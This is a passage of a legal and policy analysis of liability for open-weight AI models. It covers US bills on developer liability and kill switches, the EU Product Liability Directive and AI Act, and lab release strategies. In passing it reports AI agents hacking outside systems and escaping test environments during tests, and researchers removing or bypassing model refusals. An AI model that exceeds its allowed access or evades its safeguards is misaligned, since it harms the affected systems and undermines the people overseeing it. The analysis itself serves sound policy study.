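Under the AI LEAD Act, a foreign developer that fails to name an agent "may not deploy" its product in the United States, and the Attorney General can seek a court order to stop it from doing so. This penalty may not apply to open release, because the bill defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates a product, and a foreign laboratory that only posts weights could argue that it does neither.

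### When the deployer is the attacker

The rule about deployers helps victims only when an identifiable business deployed the model that harmed them. In the hospital's case, the missing attacker both modified and deployed the model. If the releaser has also gone bankrupt, the bill leaves the victims with nobody to sue. The bill probably doesn't cover the host either, because the host neither designs nor operates the models it stores.

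Even if the releaser were solvent, the hospital might not be able to sue under the bill, which gives that right to government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, so a court might read the word more broadly here. Otherwise the hospital would depend on state negligence law, which the bill preserves where the two do not conflict. Its injured patients could still bring federal claims.

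A patient might still recover only part of her loss. Suppose she suffers $1 million of harm and the jury attributes 80% of it to the attacker. If a developer and a deployer both contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the full amount from either defendant. The bill's wording is ambiguous, but "portion" suggests that the releaser would owe only $200,000. If the attacker was anonymous, nobody would pay the other $800,000.

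### Senate proposals on hacking by AI agents

By September 2026, AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests, and Congress was considering whether hacking law should cover the developers. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to these cases. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the companies had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks that after several such incidents the companies can no longer say they didn't know. That argument is weaker against a developer that releases open weights, because it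 may know that strangers will misuse its model but knows nothing about a particular break-in.

Hawley chaired a hearing on the problem on September 30. He argued that if a company recklessly makes an agent that crashes "a hospital ER," the people who made it should be responsible, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that they had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it.

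The bill would amend the federal hacking statute, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An agent's operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

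This standard for developers is close to negligence, whereas Hawley had earlier spoken of reckless design. The difference matters to a company that releases a model without ever testing it with the refusals removed. If nobody there suspected that the model was dangerous, the company may have been careless without being reckless, and it could face criminal charges under the near-negligence standard.

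It is also unclear who counts as an agent's developer when one organisation publishes the weights and a third party connects them to hacking tools. If the publisher does, training the model to refuse might not count as a reasonable safeguard, because anyone can train the refusals away. Reducing the hacking data used in training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more likely to count.

Criminal liability, which Murphy wants executives to face, could deter a releaser too poor to pay damages, because its managers could still go to prison. But managers who could go to prison for misjudging a release might also decide against releases that would do more good than harm. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defence and make AI more transparent. Criminal liability could discourage such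 releases even without a ban.

LaCasse reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further at the hearing, suggesting that people be allowed to sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, with strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths. If strict liability covered those who release model weights, the hospital's patients would not need to prove carelessness. The hospital would still need to prove it to recover for its ruined equipment, unless Congress extended strict liability to property damage.

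A separate group of senators was working on a broader bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting it with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described what was apparently the same draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

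For open weights, the power to block a model could matter more than the duty of care, because the government could use it before the weights were copied. A provision that overrode only state statutes written for AI might displace SB 53 and still allow negligence suits, but a broader one could end the hospital's claim.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat also floated a draft in October that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. At Hawley's hearing, most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments, which he called "morally binding."

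### A kill switch for models on a company's own servers

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea of a shutdown duty with a new bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take such steps. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

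The duty applies only to a company that operates a model, offers it through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have used more than $100 million of computing power. A laboratory that only publishes weights does not meet these conditions. Lieu confirmed in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem." He did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

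A company that sells access to a large model and also publishes its weights can turn off its own servers, but it cannot "terminate user access" to copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controlled. The federal bill lacks that limit, so the department would have to supply it by rule. When the department updates the definition of who must comply, it has to consider how companies make their weights available. It could then include companies that release weights, but including large cloud companies would achieve more, because they might have to shut down the copies they host.

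The bill has made little progress. In September a Republican senator tried to advance a similar measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked the attempt, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that he wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before its session ended.

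If it did pass, few closed developers would publish their weights to escape it. They can already turn off their own servers, so the shutdown duty would cost them little. A company that earns $5 billion a year from a model would lose about $14 million for each day of an actual shutdown. Publishing the weights would lose it most of the $5 billion, so it would be unlikely to do so unless it expected to be shut down for much of the year.

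In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A hospital that had built its scheduling system on one of those models would have had to find a replacement at once. It might reasonably choose an open-weight model next time, because neither the developer nor the government could switch off a copy running on the hospital's own computers.

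## The European Union's product liability rules for open-source software

The European Union has largely settled whether to treat AI systems as products, a question Congress is still debating. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from December 9.

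Weights published before the new rules start to apply, including those of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, remain under the 1985 law, which did not mention software. But a company that starts selling an app built on one of these models after the new rules apply will be liable under them for the whole app, including any defect in the model.

The Directive seems to cover model weights, though a releaser might argue that a file of weights is not software. The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which help courts interpret the Directive's articles, count AI systems as software but exclude "information," such as an e-book or "the mere source code of software." Weights are a little like source code because they do nothing until a program runs them, but most people download them to run them. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, read the Directive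 as covering AI models as well as systems. The Directive also covers intangible components of a product, which supports their reading.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. The EU has not postponed the deadline, but many governments will probably miss it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and seven more, including France, had started work but published no draft. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

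Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the final vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed, applies from December 9, and exempts non-commercial open-source software.

People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a government is late in putting the Directive into national law, courts will have to apply the existing national law, interpreting it as far as they can to match the Directive.

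Governments may not give victims more or less protection than the Directive does, apart from a few permitted differences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but governments may disallow this defence, which could matter for frontier models. Germany keeps the defence for nearly all products, but Finland does not allow it.

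### What counts as commercial

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity." Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does asking for users' personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility with other software. Nonprofits are presumed to act non-commercially, and posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself.

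But software that is given away can still be commercial. The Directive covers products that a business supplies "free of charge," and the recitals give the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign.

It is less clear which models are open source. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. The MIT and Apache licences grant these freedoms, but a court would have to decide whether publishing weights without the training code counts as sharing source code. Llama 4 probably doesn't qualify, because Meta bans many uses and doesn't license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU. Kimi K3's special terms for some large businesses are also hard to reconcile with a licence that grants these freedoms to anyone.

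The licence may matter less than whether the release is commercial. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, which the Directive defines as a commercial act. A university that publishes weights for research use only would probably fall outside the open-source exemption, but it could still rely on this defence. A company that publishes weights as part of its business cannot use the exemption or the defence, even if its licence is fully open. A restrictive licence can also be evidence of a commercial purpose, for example when the releaser reserves the right to negotiate with large resellers.

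### Three releasers and one injured customer

Suppose a Berlin company sells the medicines app from the earlier example, built on an open-weight model released after the new rules took effect. A defect in the model again leads a customer to drive after taking a sedative, and she is injured in a crash.

If a university released the model for free as part of its research, the Berlin company pays. Under the recitals, a firm that builds non-commercial open-source software into a product is liable for the software's defects, and the software's maker is not. The company cannot recover the cost from the university under the Directive. If the customer had instead downloaded the model and run it at home, nobody would be liable under the Directive, and she would have to prove negligence under national law.

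Now suppose the releaser is an Irish company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud-computing service. It could argue that the free release is separate from its paid business, since the recitals mention only a price and personal data as examples of payment for open-source software. But a release meant to sell something else looks much like a sponsoring campaign, so a court would probably call it commercial. The customer could then collect her full damages from either company. If she had run the model at home, she could sue the Irish company alone.

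Neither company could rely on a licence or terms of service against her, because the Directive bars any contract that excludes or limits liability to an injured person. It also bars national caps on damages. The two companies can still make agreements with each other. For example, if the releaser is a small business, the Berlin company can promise not to seek reimbursement from it. A startup could therefore publish weights commercially and leave its business users to pay any damages, provided they are able to.

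The hardest case is a Chinese laboratory that sells access to its model, publishes the weights and has no European office. It is liable as a manufacturer, but a judgment against it may be impossible to collect. For foreign products, the Directive therefore lets victims sue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Those rules work well for physical goods, but someone who downloads a model needs no importer, and the laboratory may itself have placed the model on the European market by posting it online.

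A European cloud platform that resells the model might count as a distributor. Distributors are liable only if they fail, within a month of the victim's request, to name a responsible business in the EU or the distributor that supplied them. The cloud platform might avoid liability by naming the host it downloaded the weights from. A host such as Hugging Face would probably not be liable either, because the rule for online platforms applies only to those that let consumers make contracts with traders and that make a product appear to come from them or from a trader they control.

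The table shows who would owe the customer compensation, assuming that she can prove the defect.

| Releaser | The Berlin company built the model into its app | The customer ran the model at home |
|---|---|---|
| University | Berlin company | Nobody |
| Irish cloud company | Berlin company and cloud company | Cloud company |
| Chinese laboratory | Berlin company, and the laboratory if she can collect | The laboratory, but often nobody in practice |

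If the Berlin company went bankrupt, the customer might get nothing in the first and third cases. The Directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become its manufacturer under the Directive. This happens only if the change is substantial, the original manufacturer did not control it, and the company supplies or uses the altered model commercially. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result for free does not meet the last condition, even if the change is dangerous. A company can also become a manufacturer without changing a model if it puts its own name on the model and presents it as its own.

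Product-safety law may define which changes count as substantial modifications. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial under the Directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. A careful releaser of open weights will write in its risk assessment that people are likely to remove the model's refusals. Removing them is then not a substantial modification, so a company that does so and sells the result may not become the manufacturer. Awkwardly, a releaser that never considered the problem could more easily pass liability to such a company.

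The condition about control could also expose releasers to liability. Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control over a modification that it "authorises or consents to". The Apache licence permits anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading, a commercial releaser that uses this licence controls every modification and remains liable for defects that strangers introduce. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or not prohibiting it. A court could apply the same idea to modifications and decide that a general copyright permission is not consent to a particular change. It probably should, because the literal reading would make a releaser liable for changes it has never seen.

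A modifier that becomes the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. That rule makes sense for a repaired machine, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so a court would find it hard to say which "part" produced the bad advice. Hacker and Holweg suggest testing the original model. They would hold the modifier alone liable if the original model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, and the original developer liable if it does. If both contributed, they would let the victim recover from either.

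This test works well for the medicines app. It works less well when someone removes a model's refusals. The original model would pass because it would refuse to help with an attack, even though its developer gave it the ability to carry one out. To hold that developer liable, a court would have to find that the original was defective because its refusals were so easy to remove.

### The AI Act's threshold and exemptions

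The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, places most of its duties for general-purpose models on their "provider," usually the original developer. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, proposed treating someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used at least a third as much computing power as the original training. The Commission kept the one-third figure as an indicative rule in its July 2025 guidelines.

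If the original training used $100 million of computing power, a modifier would need to spend about $33 million to reach the threshold, far more than it costs to remove a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues report that the AI Office expects very few modifiers to have duties under the Act.

Hacker and Holweg accept the AI Office's threshold as a starting point but would add a check for serious new risks. Under their test, someone who altered a model's weights to remove its refusals would usually become a provider, however little computing power it took. They would also treat every new provider that supplied the altered model commercially as a new manufacturer under the Directive. Using one definition for both laws would be simpler for businesses. But if courts adopted the threshold without the extra check, almost no modifier would become a manufacturer, and victims would have to sue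 the releaser or the firm that sold the finished product.

The AI Act also exempts open models from some requirements. A provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

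These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk," roughly those that are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Even if the weights are free, providers of these models must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

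The Directive's exemption has no such limit. A charity that published the weights of a model capable of attacking a hospital would have to meet the AI Act's safety duties, but it would owe the victims of an attack nothing under the Directive. The AI Act may help victims in the case of the Chinese laboratory. A provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Directive's definition of an authorised representative seems broad enough to include the one appointed under the AI Act. Victims might then be able to recover damages from a defendant in the EU, if the laboratory obeys the AI Act and the representative has money.

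### Injuries, property and data

Only human beings can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not qualify on their own.

These limits exclude much of the damage from the attacks described earlier. The hospital could not claim for its scanners, though patients could claim for their injuries. The self-employed builder whose bookkeeping assistant deleted her accounts would get nothing for the lost data, because she used the accounts for work. Someone who became seriously depressed after a stranger made sexual images of her could claim for the illness, but not for the invasion of privacy. The developer would owe almost nothing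 under the Directive for the $10 billion attack on a payments network, because the losses would be financial and fall mostly on businesses.

The patients would also have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If a product is defective, a third party's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals' example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. In the hospital's case, however, the attacker used the model as a tool, and it followed his instructions. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, but the examples in the recitals are an inattentive machine operator and a child, who are very different from a criminal.

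The Directive is more helpful to accident victims. The driver injured after using the medicines app could ask the court to order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to her injury, she would only have to show that the defect or link was likely, without explaining how the model works. The court would then presume it existed unless the companies proved otherwise.

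### The AI Liability Directive

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the other losses. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

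The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive left national negligence law in place. The proposal would not have created strict liability for open-weight releases, but it would have given victims help with proof, which they need most when several parties have handled a model. Hacker and Holweg call the result a significant gap. They also point out that some countries, including Germany, let people sue over the breach of a law meant to protect them, and they think the AI Act is such a law. If courts agree, a releaser that skipped the Act's risk assessment could owe damages even if it was exempt from the Product Liability Directive.

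Liability came up again in the European Parliament in October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments earlier that year. Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has taken a similar view. The AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, but the fines do not compensate people who are harmed.

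### Does the exemption let developers escape?

On one reading, the exemption only moves liability to commercial users. A company that builds a free model into a product has customers, income and a chance to test the model, so it is reasonable to hold it liable. If it expects to pay for defects in a university's model, it has reason to test that model carefully or choose one from a supplier that shares the liability. A developer that stopped selling access to its model and published the weights to promote another business would still be acting commercially, so it would not gain the exemption by switching.

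On the other reading, the exemption leaves a gap in liability wherever no business stands between the releaser and the victim. Developers might also try to create that gap by training a model for profit and giving it to a nonprofit foundation to publish. The text exempts software "developed *or* supplied" outside commercial activity, which, read literally, would cover the foundation's free release. A court could disregard the arrangement if the release promoted the company's products, but that would be harder if the company's only benefit was a better reputation.

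The first reading fits ordinary accidents better, and most developers that could afford to train a frontier model are businesses, though the second fits a laboratory funded by donations or government grants. The choice between them matters little for a large cyberattack, because the Directive excludes most of the losses and the model may not count as defective.

The Directive's rules on control may give developers a stronger incentive to publish weights. A closed developer can update its model at any time, so it stays liable for defects that appear later and for failing to supply safety updates. It must also keep up with scientific knowledge while it has control. A company that releases weights commercially can argue that it lost control of each copy at release and that courts should judge the model as it was then. The argument is weaker if the company keeps publishing updates, since the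 Directive treats the ability to supply them as control, or if courts decide that an open licence amounts to consent to later changes. If the argument succeeds, a company could reduce its liability by publishing weights even if it didn't qualify for the open-source exemption.

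## Why Chinese and American laboratories publish or withhold weights

The companies facing the most lawsuits keep their strongest models closed, which suggests that developers do not often publish weights to escape liability. OpenAI, for example, is the defendant in most of the chatbot suits described earlier and does not publish the weights of its best models. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that face little legal risk in American courts whether they publish or not.

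### How far open models trail closed ones

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

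The lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily, rising from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Raschka's method excludes unreleased models, so the full gap may be larger. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

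The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

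The simulated network had no defenders. AISI also did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result, matching GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models AISI had picked for the short tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.2's successor.

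| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

If the threat of damages makes a closed developer refuse dangerous requests, this may delay attackers by only about half a year, until they can download a comparable open-weight model. The delay is still valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models were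 widely available.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business outlet in 2024 that secrecy gives a laboratory only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect, which attracts talented staff. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it had less need to sell access.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives reasons that apply more widely. Open release brings Chinese startups attention when they are looking for investors. People who use Alibaba's Qwen models may buy more Chinese cloud services. Chinese laboratories are also short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve customers while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the serving. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes China as giving away the weights and selling the technology around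 them, and compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms.

None of these reasons involves liability. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to the models they publish, so they keep the liability of running a service and add any liability that comes with publishing. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. The company faces the same courts with either kind of model, so it more likely kept Qwen3-Max closed to charge for its best model than to avoid lawsuits.

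State policy matters too, because an order from Beijing would stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing weights much more surely than a lawsuit in California would. Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability." That month, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

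Safety has begun to affect when Chinese laboratories release weights. On August 14, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

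Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training necessarily stays with a downloaded copy. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open release look reckless, but the result fits what other researchers have found about refusals in open-weight models.

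### Meta's retreat from Llama

Meta was once the most vocal supporter of open release among large American companies. In a July 2024 essay, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model," so giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's income. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed models the way it already depended on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run.

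A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, because far more capable AI would raise new safety concerns. He also told investors that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions.

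In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) still counts Meta among the developers of open models, but the last Meta model on his timeline of key open releases is Llama 3.1, from July 2024. Nine of the timeline's ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Meta therefore moved in the opposite direction to what switching predicts. That move is consistent with chilling, but also with Zuckerberg's own reasons. Once Meta was spending heavily to compete with OpenAI and Google, giving away weights helped its competitors. His safety argument may also be sincere. Since safety and commercial interest both favored the same decision, it is impossible to tell from the decision which mattered more.

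### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said after DeepSeek-R1 appeared that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. When he announced gpt-oss, he said he wanted the world to build on open AI from the United States. Competition with China and the hope of winning developers explain the release fairly well.

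Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in the areas that worried them most. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it search the web during training. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges in a coding environment. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. The altered model was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

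In the earlier example, the hospital would accuse a careless releaser of skipping these tests. The comparison with other open models would also help OpenAI argue that an attacker could have used a competitor's model just as well. The tests show that careful testing before release is practical, but they do not show that liability influenced OpenAI, because a company would have good reason to run them whether it worried about lawsuits or only about safety.

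The timing is better evidence against the idea that laboratories switch to open weights to avoid liability. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Many more suits followed, but OpenAI did not respond by publishing the weights of its strongest models. On December 3, 2026, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's.

### Amazon's Ergo

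Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, when the model was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Amazon's business may explain the release. The company rents out computers, so it can earn money when its customers run Ergo, even though competitors can offer the same model. It also had less to lose than OpenAI by giving away a model that far behind. This is an inference from how Amazon makes money, and the company may have had other reasons.

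Avoiding liability would be a strange reason for Amazon to publish Ergo's weights. Ramakrishnan's list of suits over general-purpose models up to January 2026 includes none against Amazon, and Amazon is among the companies best able to pay if a court held it liable for an attack carried out with Ergo. Amazon gave up control of the copies when it published the weights, but plaintiffs could still easily find it.

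### What companies told investors and legislators

Liang did not cite liability in his explanation, nor did Zuckerberg in his 2024 case for open release or OpenAI in its announcement of gpt-oss. This is only weak evidence that liability did not influence them, because a company's admission that it published weights to avoid paying victims would strongly help plaintiffs in court.

Companies are franker about liability with investors and legislators. Meta has warned in its annual reports that other people may misuse the AI models it shares, which could expose it to legal liability. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in these reports, so the warning does not show that Meta considered the risk large. But Meta describes sharing models as a source of liability, while a company that published them to protect itself from lawsuits would believe the opposite.

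Meta made the same point more forcefully in 2024, when it joined critics in saying that California's SB 1047 would deter open release. Meta had reason to exaggerate because it was lobbying against the bill. Still, if it had thought that publishing weights reduced its liability, heavier liability would have made open release more attractive to it.

OpenAI asked for protection instead. It supported SB 3444, the proposed Illinois liability shield, as Wu's theory about large and well-organised companies would predict.

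### Fear of distillation and falling prices

American laboratories keep even their older models closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) attributes this partly to fear of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a more capable one. Safety cannot easily explain the practice, because releasing a model weaker than those already available for download adds little danger.

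A competitor can distil a closed model by sending it many questions and training on the answers, but the owner can limit the number of questions and close suspicious accounts. If the owner publishes the weights, the competitor can ask as many questions as its computers can handle and see the probability the model assigned to each alternative answer. An old model may therefore remain useful to a competitor after it stops being useful to an attacker.

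Distillation also matters for liability because it is another way for frontier capabilities to be released openly. A Chinese laboratory could train a model on a closed American model's answers and publish the weights. The American developer would not have chosen to publish anything, and the new model would contain none of the original's weights. A rule that made releasers liable for altered copies of their models would probably not cover the American developer, and the Chinese laboratory might be beyond a court's reach.

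Price competition gives American companies another reason to withhold weights. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models win customers largely because they are cheap. Any company with servers can offer them, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026), from Mozilla, which advocates open models, found the best open model three points behind the best closed one at 60% of the price. A laboratory that published last year's model would soon be competing with cheap copies of it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

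### Did users leave when closed models disappeared?

Displacement is hard to detect because people may choose an open model for its low price even if closed models are unrestricted. The clearest natural experiment began on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. GLM-5.2 drew intense attention the following weekend. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent and that prominent people in Silicon Valley had praised it.

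Praise is not evidence of how many Anthropic customers moved to Z.ai because of the order. Customers could also have moved because GLM-5.2 was cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's other models remained available, and an export order, rather than the threat of damages, caused the suspension.

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the export control order was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The government lifted it after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Liability would face the same problem, because a court order or large judgment that removed a closed model from the market would achieve less if an open model could do similar work.

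### Collecting from a Chinese laboratory

Suppose the hospital's attacker had used GLM-5.3. The hospital would have excellent evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because Z.ai warned about the model's hacking ability before publishing it. According to CAISI, Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors valued it at $65 billion on July 17. But its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. It could therefore pay a $10 billion judgment only by selling shares or assets, and the judgment itself would depress its share price.

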